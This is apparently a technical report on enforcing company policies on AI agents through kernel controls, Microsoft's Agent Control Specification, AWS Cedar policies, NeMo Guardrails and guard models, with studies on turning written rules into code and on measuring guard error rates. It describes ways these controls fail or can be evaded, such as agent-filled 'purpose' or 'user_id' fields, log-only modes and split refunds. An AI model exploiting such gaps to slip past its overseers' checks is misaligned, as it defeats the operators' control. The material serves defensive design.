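The kernel can't enforce the retailer's refund limit because it can detect that a process connects to the payment service, but not that the request is for $620. In a separate test on 361 workplace tasks, ActPlane stopped 78 of the 106 unsafe outcomes that occurred without it. The other 28 involved harmful chat messages, the contents of files, or changes inside another service, such as a database. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it.

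Zheng and colleagues' survey of 64 projects gives an idea of what share of policies can be checked at each place in the stack. They found 1,361 policies in the instruction files that programmers write for coding agents. About 45% concerned commands, files or connections that ActPlane can control. Another 38% required reading a file's contents, and 17% concerned matters such as tone or explanation, which only a person or a model can judge.

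### Microsoft's Agent Control Specification

In June 2026, Microsoft published the Agent Control Specification (ACS), a common format for connecting policies to agents, along with open-source software that applies it. ACS defines when the agent's software requests a decision, what information it sends and what answers it can receive, but doesn't replace Rego or Cedar.

The software that runs the agent, which ACS calls the host, can ask at eight points:

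| Point | When the host asks | What the retailer could check |
|---|---|---|
| `agent_startup` | Before a session begins | Whether the right configuration is in place |
| `input` | When the customer's message arrives | The topic rule |
| `pre_model_call` | Before the model receives its full input | Card numbers anywhere in that input |
| `post_model_call` | After the model answers, before the host acts | A promised refund that nobody has approved |
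| `pre_tool_call` | Before a tool runs | The $500 limit |
| `post_tool_call` | Before the tool's result reaches the model | The card number in the order record |
| `output` | Before the reply leaves | Card numbers in the reply |
| `agent_shutdown` | When the session ends | The session's total refunds, for the log |

A file called a manifest connects policies to these points. The retailer's might read:

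```yaml
agent_control_specification_version: "0.3.1-beta"
policies:
  refund_policy:
    type: rego
    query: data.refunds.verdict
    bundle: ./refund-rules
intervention_points:
  pre_tool_call:
    policy:
      id: refund_policy
    tool_name_from: "$.tool_call.name"
    policy_target_kind: tool_args
    policy_target: "$.tool_call.args"
tools:
  process_refund:
    id: process_refund
    type: Tool
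```

The file tells ACS to run the Rego rules in `refund-rules` before each tool call and to look at the call's arguments. When the agent requests $620, ACS builds a standard input for the policy engine, shown here in simplified form:

```json
{
  "intervention_point": "pre_tool_call",
  "policy_target": {
    "kind": "tool_args",
    "value": { "orderId": "48213", "amount": 620 }
  },
  "snapshot": { "supervisor_approved": false },
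  "annotations": { "injection_score": 0.02 },
  "tool": { "name": "process_refund" }
}
```

The `snapshot` holds the host's information about the session, such as earlier tool calls and approvals. The `annotations` come from classifiers or other services that ACS calls before it runs the policy. A Rego rule can therefore combine an amount, an approval and a classifier's score in one decision.

Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, the reference page for the toolkit's version, lists five verdicts. `allow` lets the action proceed, `deny` blocks it, and `warn` lets it proceed but records a warning. `transform` replaces the content, for example by masking the card number in a reply. `escalate` sends the action to a person for approval, and the host must block the action if no approval system is available. Escalation suits the retailer's supervisor rule better than Cedar's choice between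 Allow and Deny.

If ACS itself hits an error, it returns `deny` and leaves the content unchanged. This protects the retailer when a policy file is broken or a classifier's output is unusable. However, ACS cannot stop an action on its own, so this gives no protection if the host does not call ACS or does not act on the result.

### Are the controls as scattered as Microsoft argues?

Microsoft justifies ACS by arguing that companies spread their rules over too many places. It says system prompts can't enforce rules, and checks in application code are hard to audit and reuse. Classifiers usually receive isolated text, without information about which tool is about to run. Each framework has its own hooks, so a company with three frameworks writes the same rule three times. Policy engines such as OPA and Cedar give reliable decisions but don't determine when an agent's work requires one. Microsoft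 concludes that a security team has no single place to write or inspect the rules.

The description fits the retailer well. Its topic rule is a prompt in a NeMo folder, its refund limit is a Cedar policy at a gateway, and its general instructions are in `config.yml`. Microsoft offers no figures, only reports from customers. The survey by Zheng and colleagues supports part of the argument, since it found well over a thousand rules in files that agents read as instructions. But it covered open-source coding projects and didn't examine whether the same rules also existed elsewhere as enforced checks.

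AgentCore's policies had been generally available for three months, and a security team could use them to govern tool calls from agents in any framework, so the claim that no standard mechanism existed is too strong. AgentCore's gateway covers only tools and ties the company to Amazon's service, whereas ACS also covers the model's input and output and works with any provider. But a company can set up its network so that tool calls must pass through the gateway, and ACS has no equivalent.

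ACS also centralises only part of the work. Teams can load the same manifest, but each must call ACS at the right points in its own software and supply the facts that the rules need. Microsoft's example of a risky action is posting to Slack after the agent has read a confidential document. ACS can detect this only if the host has kept track of the document and put it in the snapshot. Microsoft tests that its libraries for different programming languages return the same verdict for the same snapshot, but two teams that record approvals differently will send different snapshots, and the same rule may then allow a refund in one agent and block it in the other.

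It can be reasonable to have checks in several places. Microsoft's list of limitations recommends separate layers for model safety, agent actions, business logic and network isolation. The problem Microsoft describes is that people write the same rule several times and nobody can see all the copies. A shared manifest helps, provided someone checks which agents use it. As of the June version, ACS was a public preview, and Microsoft warned that the format could change.

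### How much time the checks take

Microsoft advertises that its rule engine makes 99% of decisions in under 0.1 milliseconds. Microsoft's *Governance Overhead Benchmark* (2026) supports the figure for the rule engine alone. The toolkit's other functions take longer, mainly because of a log that uses cryptographic hashes to reveal tampering.

| What runs | Median | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
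| Rule check only | 0.009 ms | 0.032 ms |
| Rule check, trust score, privilege check and log | 0.069 ms | 0.416 ms |

Microsoft measured both inside one process on a single computer, with no network. A sidecar adds a local connection. AI Agent Assembly's *PolicyService CheckAction RPC*, a benchmark from a small open-source project, measured such a check at a median of 0.14 milliseconds and a 99th percentile of 0.80 milliseconds, under a load of 1,000 requests a second. When agents on different machines exchange messages, Microsoft expects 5 to 50 milliseconds per message, mostly for checking signatures and crossing the network.

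Even 50 milliseconds is short compared with a single call to a language model, which Microsoft says takes 200 to 2,000 milliseconds. Microsoft calculates from these figures that its checks add less than 0.04% to the total time, which is true for the median. At the 99th percentile with the full set of functions, they add about 0.2% to the time of a fast model call, which is still negligible.

A guard model is slower than a rule check because it runs the text through a neural network, often one with billions of parameters, which typically takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds. Suppose the retailer's agent needs three 900-millisecond model calls to handle a refund: one to look up the order, one to request the payment and one to write the reply. It also makes two tool calls, each with a rule check that takes 0.4 milliseconds. A guard model takes 100 milliseconds to check the customer's message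 and another 100 to check the reply.

```
model calls      3 × 900    = 2,700.0 ms
guard model      2 × 100    =   200.0 ms
rule checks      2 × 0.4    =     0.8 ms
total                         2,900.8 ms
```

The retailer could add a hundred more rules without customers noticing a delay. Each additional guard model would cost money to run and would add a noticeable delay if it ran in sequence. AWS also charges for policy evaluations by use.

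ActPlane slows the machine's ordinary work. With 32 rules, it slowed a replay of an agent's tool actions by 1.9% and Linux kernel compilation by 6.5%. With 100 rules, opening a file took 13.4 microseconds instead of 0.6. These delays would hardly affect an agent that waits several seconds for each model reply.

### Hiding the delay with speculative generation

NeMo Guardrails can run the input check and the main model at the same time, which NVIDIA calls speculative generation. If the check takes 100 milliseconds and the reply 900, the times are:

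```
in sequence:   100 + 900      = 1,000 ms
in parallel:   max(100, 900)  =   900 ms
```

Running the check while the model generates its reply saves the shorter of the two times. NeMo holds the reply until the check has finished, so the customer doesn't receive an answer to a message that the check rejects. Any output rails run afterwards and add their own delay.

Running the check while the model replies wastes work on rejected messages. Nvidia assumes that 2% of requests are unsafe, so out of 10,000 messages, the model would start 200 replies that are then discarded. In this example the check finishes first, and NeMo cancels each of those replies after 100 of its 900 milliseconds, before most of the text is written. If the check were slower than the reply, the company would pay for all 200 replies in full. A shop whose customers often ask off-topic questions would reject far more than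 2% of messages.

The retailer couldn't use speculative generation with its current configuration. The feature requires a newer NeMo engine, IORails, which supports only a few ready-made checks and doesn't support `self check input` or the card-number mask. When NeMo finds an unsupported check, it issues a warning and falls back to its older engine. The checks still run, so protection isn't weakened, but the expected speed gain is lost. Programmers who want to rule out this fallback can set `require_iorails=True`, which prevents NeMo from starting if a check is unsupported.

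### Settings that change the protection

One of Nvidia's sample configurations checks streamed replies in pieces of 200 tokens and sets `stream_first: True`, which sends the text to the customer before the output rails have checked it. A card number takes up only a few tokens, so the customer could read the whole number before the check finds it. The check can then stop the rest of the reply but can't take the number back. With `stream_first: False`, customers wait a little for each piece, but the mask can hide the number before the text is sent.

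Running several rails in parallel saves time but can change their results. Nvidia warns that when an input rail edits the message, running rails in parallel can cause race conditions, in which the outcome depends on which check finishes first. Suppose one rail masks card numbers in a customer's message and another sends the message to an outside company's classifier. The classifier receives the masked text if the rails run in that order, but it may receive the card number if they run in parallel. The two configurations differ only in the line `parallel: True`.

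In AgentCore, one setting can turn off enforcement of every rule. If a company attaches a policy engine to a gateway in log-only mode, the gateway records decisions without applying them. AWS notes that this overrides the mode of each individual policy. Because AWS stores the engine's mode with the gateway, the list of policies would still show the refund limit as `ACTIVE`, and a compliance officer who checked only the list would wrongly conclude that the limit was in force.

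Companies also have to decide what happens when a check breaks. Microsoft's *ADR 0013* (2026), a design decision record for the toolkit, chooses to fail closed, so any error during a policy check leads to a refusal, and no setting can change that. It argues mainly that attackers could otherwise switch off the rules by causing errors, for instance by sending malformed data. It accepts that a mistyped pattern will block legitimate actions until someone fixes it, but argues that people notice blocked actions quickly, while errors that let actions through can stay hidden.

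This reasoning is convincing for refunds, because a customer who waits an hour for $120 is harmed less than a shop that pays out thousands to a fraudster. It's less convincing for the topic rule, where a broken guard model would stop the chatbot from replying at all, just to prevent occasional off-topic remarks about things like the weather. A retailer might reasonably let that check fail open and raise an alarm. The toolkit is also less strict than the decision record suggests, because its engine allows everything when it has no policies, though it refuses everything when a policy is broken.

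### A correct rule that the software didn't apply

In early 2026, a fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, an AI assistant for office work, showed that a company can configure a rule correctly and still not be protected. Microsoft's customers can set a data loss prevention policy that stops Copilot from using emails and documents labelled "Confidential". Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes Microsoft's February 3 service advisory, which attributed the fault to a "code issue". Copilot was picking up labelled emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders, but other folders did not appear to be affected.

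Customers had reported the problem on January 21, almost two weeks before that advisory. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that Microsoft has since deployed a fix. It adds that a sent email often contains the messages it replies to, so confidential text from other people was presumably included. Microsoft's notice also appeared on a support site for the National Health Service (NHS) in England. According to TahawulTech, the NHS said the contents of the emails stayed with their authors and no patient information was exposed.

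The known harm was limited. Microsoft said that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see, because Copilot summarised users' own emails for them. The company also said that its "data protection policies remained intact", in the same statement, quoted in Briefly's *Microsoft error sees confidential emails exposed to AI tool Copilot*. The customers' rules hadn't changed, but Copilot didn't apply them in two folders. An administrator couldn't have found the fault by reviewing the policy, but would have seen it after saving a labelled draft and asking Copilot to summarise it.

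## How faithfully does a written company policy become code?

A policy engine enforces the rule in its file, even if the company meant something else. The rule usually starts as a sentence in a handbook, such as "refunds of $500 or more need approval". A shop assistant can ask a manager about odd cases, but a programmer has to decide them in advance and may do so without noticing.

### What one sentence leaves open

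| Question | Possible answers | A case in which they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Which currency? | US dollars only, or the equivalent in any currency | A refund of £450 |
| What counts as a refund? | Money only, or store credit as well | $600 in store credit |
| What does the limit apply to? | Each payment, or the total for an order | Two refunds of $310 on one order |
| Who may approve? | Any supervisor, or any supervisor except the customer | A supervisor returns a coffee machine bought from the shop |
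| What does an approval cover? | The order, or the exact amount | Approval for $620, then a request for $700 |
| How long does an approval last? | Until the chat ends, or until the shop has paid | Approval on Monday, payment on Wednesday |

Each of these answers can lead to valid code. The retailer's Dogwood rule includes several of them, since it treats an approval as valid for thirty minutes and for one order and one amount. Nothing in the handbook supports choosing thirty minutes over ten or sixty.

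Units also cause errors. If the refund tool counts in cents, a limit written as 500 sends every refund of $5 or more to a supervisor. The boundary is also easy to shift, even though the retailer's sentence states it. An example in AWS's toolkit guide stops the agent at exactly $500, while the bank's rule in AWS's post on turning prose into Dogwood requires no approval at that amount.

The same post advises policy authors to settle such points in the written policy. "Recently" has to be replaced with something like "within the past 30 minutes" before it can be translated into code. "No more than three transfers per hour" could mean three by one caller or three from one account, and the code has to specify which.

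### How many written rules fit into code

Some rules are hard to turn into code, however carefully they are worded. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, a 2026 paper by Hong, She and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, estimates how common such rules are. The researchers went through the written policies for three agents: an airline's customer-service agent, an in-car voice assistant and an assistant for electronic medical records. They judged whether ordinary program logic could enforce each requirement, for instance by checking a tool call's arguments or showing the user a fixed confirmation prompt.

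| Agent | Candidate requirements | Actual rules for the agent | Enforceable by program logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 120 | 51 | 42 |
| In-car assistant | 18 | 18 | 17 |
| Medical records | 88 | 57 | 34 |
| Total | 226 | 126 | 93 |

Program logic could enforce 93 of the actual rules (74%), and 88 of those needed only simple checks. The other five, all medical, required tracking the order of events or the flow of data. This is encouraging for a retailer that wants to use plain Cedar.

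The numbers drop so much in the second column because many sentences in a policy aren't rules. More than half of the sentences in the airline's policy were removed, including ones that only give information, such as what a user's profile contains. Somebody has to separate the rules from the other sentences before any coding starts.

A typical company handbook would probably do worse than 74%, because Hong and colleagues tested how well precise policies become code. They reviewed 80 safety and security benchmarks for agents and found only seven with requirements precise enough to verify. The airline and in-car policies come from those seven. The medical agent had no policy, so they asked GPT-5.2 to write verifiable rules and added others from an automated hazard analysis.

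The rules that were hard to code governed tone, forbade the agent to state anything it had no source for, prescribed the order of steps in a conversation, or relied on common sense. The airline's agent, for example, must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and a program can't tell what counts as asking. Hong and colleagues suggest that a company could block the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A program can enforce that, but it is a different rule, because a customer who writes "I want something back for the delay" would no longer qualify.

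Even an enforceable rule can lose part of its meaning when it is turned into code. To ensure that customers cancel only their own tickets, the researchers added a `user_id` field to the cancellation tool and compared it with the ticket's owner. But the agent fills in that field, so an agent that looked up the owner and entered the owner's ID on behalf of a stranger would pass the check.

Hong and colleagues hand-coded 23 of the 88 medical rules for a test with running agents. Most of the omissions had little to do with programming effort. Of the other 65 rules, 31 weren't rules the agent could follow, 23 needed judgement, and the benchmark's software already enforced one. The remaining ten required medical knowledge that the researchers lacked but a pharmacist could have supplied, such as the appropriate dosage units for each drug.

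The coded rules did not make the agents less useful. With GPT-5, the share of tasks completed rose from 68% to 70% for the airline agent and from 59% to 72% for the in-car assistant. The airline test had only 50 tasks, so the airline agent's gain could easily be chance.

### Drafting Cedar with a model

People can manage twenty-three rules by hand, but some companies have far more. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that LoanLogics, which sells mortgage audit technology, wants its agents to follow the thousands of policies that lenders receive from government agencies, investors and banks. At that scale, companies will want a model to write the first draft of the code.

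Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, describe a pipeline for this. They work at Sondera, a company that publishes software for enforcing policies on agents. The pipeline has four steps:

1. A program generates a Cedar schema from the definitions of the agent's tools.
2. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, receives the schema, the tool definitions, the agent's system prompt and the written policy, and drafts Cedar rules.
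3. A deterministic critic, built on Cedar's own tools, looks for syntax errors, names missing from the schema, rules that have no effect and rules that conflict. It sends any errors back to the drafting model, up to three times.
4. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compares the rules with the prose and scores them against a rubric.

The loop ends when the rules pass both critics. Mondl and colleagues ran it on the 88-rule medical policy. They also had Claude Opus 4.7 copy further constraints into Cedar from the software Hong and colleagues had written, to make the two sets of rules comparable. Then they replayed recorded agent runs and counted how many the Cedar rules would have blocked.

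| Tasks | Agent's tools | All runs blocked | Runs with a write attempt blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Raw web requests | 91 of 300 | 89 of 89 |
| Ordinary | One tool per function | 173 of 300 | 79 of 84 |
| Ordinary | The same, with Hong and colleagues' guardrails | 167 of 300 | 85 of 86 |
| Adversarial | Raw web requests | 36 of 50 | 34 of 34 |
| Adversarial | One tool per function | 41 of 50 | 33 of 33 |
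| Adversarial | The same, with Hong and colleagues' guardrails | 42 of 49 | 32 of 32 |

Mondl and colleagues' rules blocked between 94% and 100% of the runs that included an attempt to add something to a patient's record, such as a measurement or a prescription. They take this as evidence that their rules cover more of the written policy than the 23 hand-coded rules do.

### What the block rates mean

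A single line of Cedar that forbids all writes would score 100% in every row of the last column. The problem is clearest in the ordinary tasks, which are the everyday work a hospital would buy the agent for and don't test whether the agent will break a rule. The Cedar rules stopped nearly every run of these tasks that tried to record anything.

Many of these blocks may have been correct, because the written policy requires the user to confirm each write and an agent that skipped this step broke the policy. But the agent may also have asked for confirmation in a form that the rules did not cover. The study does not report a check of which blocks were right, so we can't tell these cases apart. Mondl and colleagues state that they measured coverage, not usefulness. They also replayed old runs, so the agent could not respond to a refusal. In live use, it might have asked for the missing confirmation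 and finished the task.

The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, both concern the confirmation step. One requires the agent to restate the patient's identity before a write, and the other requires the user to confirm the write. Both read the same flag, `pending_write_confirmed`, so they are effectively one check that appears twice in the totals.

The rules also blocked lookups. In the second row of the table, 79 of the 173 blocked runs contained a write attempt, and the other 94 contained only lookups. These figures contradict the claim by Mondl and colleagues that Cedar cannot block a run without a write attempt.

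The printed rules help explain such blocks, because they differ from the prose in several places:

| Written policy | What the code checks | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Before a write, restate the patient's name with the birth date, the record number or both | Whether the agent restated the record number and the birth date | Name and birth date alone no longer suffice |
| Retrieve only what is needed | Whether a lookup asks for more than 50 records | The policy contains no such number |
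| For a possible duplicate, ask whether the user wants a new entry | Whether the entry matches an earlier one | The user can't authorise a second entry |
| After a tool error, stop, report it and propose next steps | Whether the last tool call failed | The agent can't retry with a corrected request |
| Use patient data only for patient care | Whether the `purpose` field contains "patient care" | The agent fills in the field itself |

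The first four changes make the rule stricter or add an invented detail. The last makes the rule nearly useless against a manipulated agent, which could enter "patient care" for any request.

Several of these decisions don't appear in the Cedar rules, because ordinary program code computes the flags that the rules use. One rule forbids a prescription unless `user_confirmed_allergy_check` is true. According to a comment in the file, the flag becomes true when an earlier message from the user matches a pattern with words such as "allergy", "checked", "reviewed" and "none". If any one of those words is enough, a doctor who writes "I checked the address" would set the flag to true, and an auditor who read only the Cedar rule would miss the error.

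The rule set also begins by permitting every action, the reverse of Cedar's default deny. If the drafting model misses a clause of the written policy, the engine allows whatever that clause forbade. It's hard to tell how many clauses this affects, because Mondl and colleagues do not report how many of the 88 rules their Cedar covers. According to the header of the printed file, the policy has 56 clauses, but the Cedar rules that cite the policy as their source draw on only 17 of them. Many of the other clauses concern the agent's wording or clinical reasoning, which Cedar can't check.

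A language model wrote most of the policy and no hospital has ever used it, so there is nobody to ask which translations are right. A company translating its own handbook could ask the people who wrote or use it.

### From design documents to prompts

Many companies never write a clean list of rules for an agent, but their programmers write product requirements and technical designs that mention rules in passing. The method in *Policy-as-Prompt* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025), developed at the data storage company Pure Storage, reads these documents together with prompts from the application's source code.

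A language model picks out the sentences that state a rule and sorts them into four groups: inputs the agent should accept, inputs it should refuse, outputs it may produce and outputs it may not. A second model checks the result. The method then attaches examples from the documents to each rule. This produces a "policy tree" in which every rule is linked to the sentence it came from.

The method turns the tree into two prompts, one for judging messages to the agent and one for judging its replies. A model given either prompt returns a verdict and a short reason, and the software allows the text, blocks it or raises an alert. The written policy thus becomes configuration for a guard model, with no deterministic rules at any point.

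Security engineers review the prompts before they go live. They can approve a prompt, reject it so that the method generates a new one, or edit it directly. Direct edits don't change the tree, so after a few of them the source links would no longer cover everything the guard model enforces.

Kholkar and Ahuja compared the extracted rules with lists that security engineers had written for two internal applications. The best model they report, OpenAI's o1, found 53% of the listed rules for a human resources assistant and 19% for a security operations tool. GPT-4o then judged 100 inputs and 100 outputs for each application, and was correct 68% to 73% of the time. Newer models would probably extract more rules. The prompt wording favoured GPT models, so the comparison between models is unreliable.

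The engineers nevertheless approved both policies after minimal changes. The paper does not explain why they did so despite the low extraction rates. Perhaps a missing rule is harder to notice in a draft than a wrong one.

The paper's examples for the human resources assistant show how two sensible rules can clash. The guard model allows "Update my address on Workday" because it concerns human resources, but blocks "My address is 21 Victoria St" because it contains personal data. An employee could therefore ask to update their address but not provide the new one.

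### AWS's authoring tools

AWS recommends reducing a policy document to its rules, with no background or commentary, before using AWS's tool for translating prose into Dogwood. The tool splits compound sentences into single rules and sets aside any that Dogwood can't express. A model translates the rest, using the names in the tool schema. Dogwood's compiler then checks each translation and returns any errors to the model, which can retry a limited number of times.

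The user receives one list that pairs each generated policy with its source sentence, and a second list of the sentences that the tool set aside. The second list may be more useful, because the company can see from it which rules need some other control. Policy-as-Prompt has no such filter, since a prompt can hold any sentence, however vague.

Some of the sentences on AWS's second list are too vague to turn into code, such as a duty to act in the customer's best financial interest. Others are precise, but Dogwood still can't enforce them. It can't deny wire transfers on weekends and bank holidays because it can't read the day of the week. It also can't redact a Social Security number before the agent stores a note, because a policy can allow or refuse a call but not edit it.

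In AWS's examples, the English text already contains much of the detail the code needs. The source sentence for its refund rule requires a supervisor to have approved the same charge within the last 30 minutes. The retailer's sentence specifies neither the supervisor nor the time limit, so a tool translating it into code would have to make up details or leave something out.

The choice between `permit` and `forbid` can also change a rule's meaning. AWS explains that the tool turns rules that grant something into `permit` policies and rules that limit something into `forbid` policies. One of its source sentences reads, in short, "do not initiate a transfer unless" the caller has verified their identity. This sounds like a limit, but the tool generates a `permit`. A later `permit` for small transfers would therefore let callers skip the verification, even though the handbook sentence hasn't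 changed.

AWS's post doesn't report how often the translations are correct. AWS's *start-policy-generation*, a reference page for the command that starts such a translation into Cedar, warns that complex cases may need refinement and advises users to review and test the results before use. The service deletes generated drafts after seven days, so a company that wants a record of them has to save them.

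AWS extended the idea in December 2026 with Greenlight, a service in preview. As Pogorelec describes it, a model drafts policies from procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls. Automated reasoning then flags conflicting rules and finds ways the agent could reach resources it shouldn't. Before accepting a change, a team can see which recorded calls the change would block. Millward (2026), in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*, quotes AWS executive Ruba Borno telling consultants and resellers that the service lets customers "write agent rules in plain language and then enforce them". At the same event, AWS chief executive Matt Garman told them that customers "need your help" to implement such tools.

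Greenlight can also propose new rules from records of the agent's recent activity, but what the agent did may differ from what the company wanted. If the retailer's agent had been splitting large refunds for a month, the logs could make this look like normal practice. Hong and colleagues had a related problem when they tried to infer policies from the expected answers in existing benchmarks. In one benchmark for sales agents, the agent was supposed to refuse a question about a sales lead as a privacy violation but answer a nearly identical question in another task, so no single rule fitted both. A person decides whether to accept each of Greenlight's proposals and would have to spot such cases.

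### What a checker can establish, and who can judge the rest

Static checks, such as Cedar's validator and analysis tools, can establish that rules are valid and consistent, but not that they match what the company wanted.

Two of the printed medical rules show how much can get past such checks. The written policy tells the agent not to mark an order as urgent ("stat") unless the user has said so. One Cedar rule enforces exactly that. Another, which Claude copied from Hong and colleagues' software, forbids any priority other than "stat". Together they treat an order as follows:

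| Priority in the order | Did the user ask for urgency? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| "stat" | Yes | Allow |
| "stat" | No | Deny |
| "routine" | No | Deny |
| None given | No | Allow |

Both rules are valid, each has an effect, and some orders satisfy both, so a check for contradictions would not flag them. Yet an agent that correctly labels a routine blood test as routine can't order it. The second rule fired 280 times in the replayed runs. It probably suited the benchmark's tasks, but a hospital would have no reason to want it.

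A model-based critic can compare code with prose, so it may catch an exception that the drafting model dropped. It might also have flagged the change from "only what is needed" to 50 records. But it works from the same sentence as the drafting model. If the retailer's handbook doesn't specify whether two refunds of $310 count as one, the critic can't determine that either, and may approve whichever reading the code contains.

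Only someone who knows a rule's purpose can judge whether the code is faithful to it. AWS's post leaves that judgement to the document's owner. Mondl and colleagues argue that security engineers can audit generated policies because Cedar is readable. An engineer can find the number 50 in the medical rules, but a clinician has to decide whether 50 is too many. Kholkar and Ahuja relied on security engineers to review the rules for the human resources assistant and to write the list they measured it against. Their paper mentions no reviewers from human resources.

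The owner of a rule can check it without reading code. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announces a workflow for a related product, which checks a model's answers against a formal policy. Customers improve the policy with tests they write in ordinary language. The retailer could similarly ask a returns manager to decide the six refund cases at the start of this section, which would take a few minutes each. If the manager wants a supervisor to see the second $310 refund, the programmer knows that `amount < 500` is the wrong rule, even though it passes every static check.

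## How accurate are guardrail decisions, and how is that measured?

Once the returns manager decides what the $500 rule means, a policy engine applies it the same way to every refund. A guard model that checks messages against the topic rule will get some wrong. The retailer needs to know how many, and whether the mistakes mostly turn away honest customers or let off-topic requests through.

### Counting the errors

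To measure a guard, testers need a set of messages for which somebody has already decided the right answer, known as the label. Each message then falls into one of four groups:

| | The guard blocks it | The guard lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| The message breaks the rule | Correct block | False approval |
| The message is legitimate | False block | Correct approval |

Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Guardrail*, give these counts for a guard that the ride-hailing company Uber developed for its customer-facing agents. In their main test, 996 messages broke the rules and 1,004 were legitimate. The best version of the guard made 949 correct blocks, 47 false approvals, 36 false blocks and 968 correct approvals. The usual measures follow from those four numbers:

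```
recall               = 949 / (949 + 47)     = 95.3%
false approval rate  =  47 / (949 + 47)     =  4.7%
false block rate     =  36 / (36 + 968)     =  3.6%
precision            = 949 / (949 + 36)     = 96.3%
accuracy             = (949 + 968) / 2,000  = 95.9%
```

Recall is the share of violations that the guard catches, and the false approval rate is the share it misses. The false block rate and precision are easier to confuse. The false block rate is the share of legitimate messages that the guard blocks, which matters to honest customers. Precision is the share of blocks that are correct, which a manager could find by reading the blocked messages. The block rates that Mondl and colleagues reported for generated Cedar are none of these four measures, because they came without labels.

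Researchers often combine precision and recall into F1, their harmonic mean. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) advises against replacing the two with a single score, because a false block may only waste a reviewer's time, while a missed violation goes through. The paper's guard, which searches text for listed patterns, reached a precision of 0.733 and a recall of 0.688 on 29 cases, eleven of them written to evade the list. According to the paper, such figures describe the ways a guard fails but can't predict how often it would fail on ordinary traffic.

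A guard's error rates also depend on how strict the company makes it. Shang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPolicyForge*, trained a guard at AWS that rates each tool call from 0 (pass) to 4 (block). When only a 4 stopped the call, the guard let a violation through in 8.2% of the test sessions that contained one, and wrongly blocked something in 7.5% of the harmless sessions. When the same ratings were used but a 2 or a 3 also stopped the call, the rate of missed violations fell to 3.0% and the rate of wrongful blocks rose to 12.5%.

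### When violations are rare

Half of Uber's test messages broke the rules. In a shop's real traffic the share is probably far smaller. Suppose that 1% of 1,000,000 messages should be blocked, and that the guard has a false approval rate of 4.7% and a false block rate of 3.7%, roughly Uber's figures:

```
messages that break the rule          10,000
    blocked             95.3%          9,530
    let through          4.7%            470

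legitimate messages                  990,000
    blocked              3.7%         36,630
    let through         96.3%        953,370

precision = 9,530 / (9,530 + 36,630) = 20.6%
```

Only about one block in five is right. The guard is as good as it was in the test, but legitimate messages now outnumber violations by 99 to 1, so a small share of them is a large number. If π is the share of messages that break the rule, the general formula is:

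```
precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false block rate)
```

| Share of messages that break the rule | Precision of the same guard |
|---|---|
| 50% | 96.3% |
| 10% | 74.1% |
| 1% | 20.6% |
| 0.1% | 2.5% |

Accuracy does not reveal this problem. In the 1% example the guard is right about 96.3% of all messages, but a guard that never blocked anything would be right about 99%. F1 also depends on the mix of messages, falling from about 96% in a half-and-half test to 34% here. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026), which tested 23 models, therefore uses Youden's J, which is recall minus the false block rate. For this guard J is 91.6 points whatever the mix. This makes J useful for comparing guards on different test sets, but a retailer still has to know the mix to work out how many customers it will turn away.

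The rarity of violations also makes the false approval rate hard to measure in live use. In the example, 470 of the 953,840 approved messages were violations, so an employee would have to read about 2,000 randomly chosen approved messages, on average, to find one. False blocks are much easier to find because they make up four out of five blocked messages.

Adding more checks multiplies the chances of a false block. If five independent checks each wrongly block 1% of legitimate messages, the share that at least one of them blocks is:

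```
1 − (1 − 0.01)^5 = 4.9%
```

The total share of harmless messages wrongly flagged is lower if the checks tend to make mistakes on the same messages. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* accounts for this overlap by counting a harmless action only once, even if several of the 23 rules wrongly flag it.

The same arithmetic applies when one guard checks an agent many times. Shang and colleagues ran their guard on recorded multi-agent sessions from another benchmark, VIOLA, averaging about 15 calls each. It wrongly flagged 12 of the 18 harmless sessions. If errors were independent, a false alarm on 7% of calls would produce that result. Eighteen sessions are too few for a reliable rate, but a company whose agent makes many tool calls per task should ask for error rates per task as well as per call.

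### Uber's allowlist guard

The Uber study is unusually useful for the retailer because it tests something close to the topic rule. Pal and colleagues wanted a guard that would reject both attacks and harmless requests outside an agent's job. They wrote a benchmark called PAGE, with 2,180 labelled customer messages and agent replies for four imaginary agents that handle office work, Slack messages, banking and travel.

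The harmless messages came partly from an existing benchmark and partly from Claude Opus 4.8. The model refused to write attacks, so the researchers generated most of them from templates. The hardest off-topic cases were valid requests that contained no suspicious wording but went to the wrong agent, such as a hotel booking sent to the banking agent.

The same model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, judged 2,000 of the messages under five sets of instructions. The baseline was a general description of the agent. The others used an allowlist describing permitted requests and replies, a blocklist describing forbidden ones, or both. The researchers refined the allowlist once, after studying its errors.

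| Instructions | Accuracy | Attacks caught | Off-topic messages caught | False block rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General description | 85.7% | 92.6% | 57.3% | 3.7% |
| Allowlist | 93.2% | 96.8% | 83.3% | 3.7% |
| Refined allowlist | 95.9% | 97.0% | 93.5% | 3.6% |
| Blocklist | 71.2% | 87.2% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| Refined allowlist and blocklist | 94.9% | 99.2% | 96.8% | 8.2% |

The blocklist did badly because, like the retailer's Colang script for weather questions and CVs, it catches little beyond what somebody thought to list.

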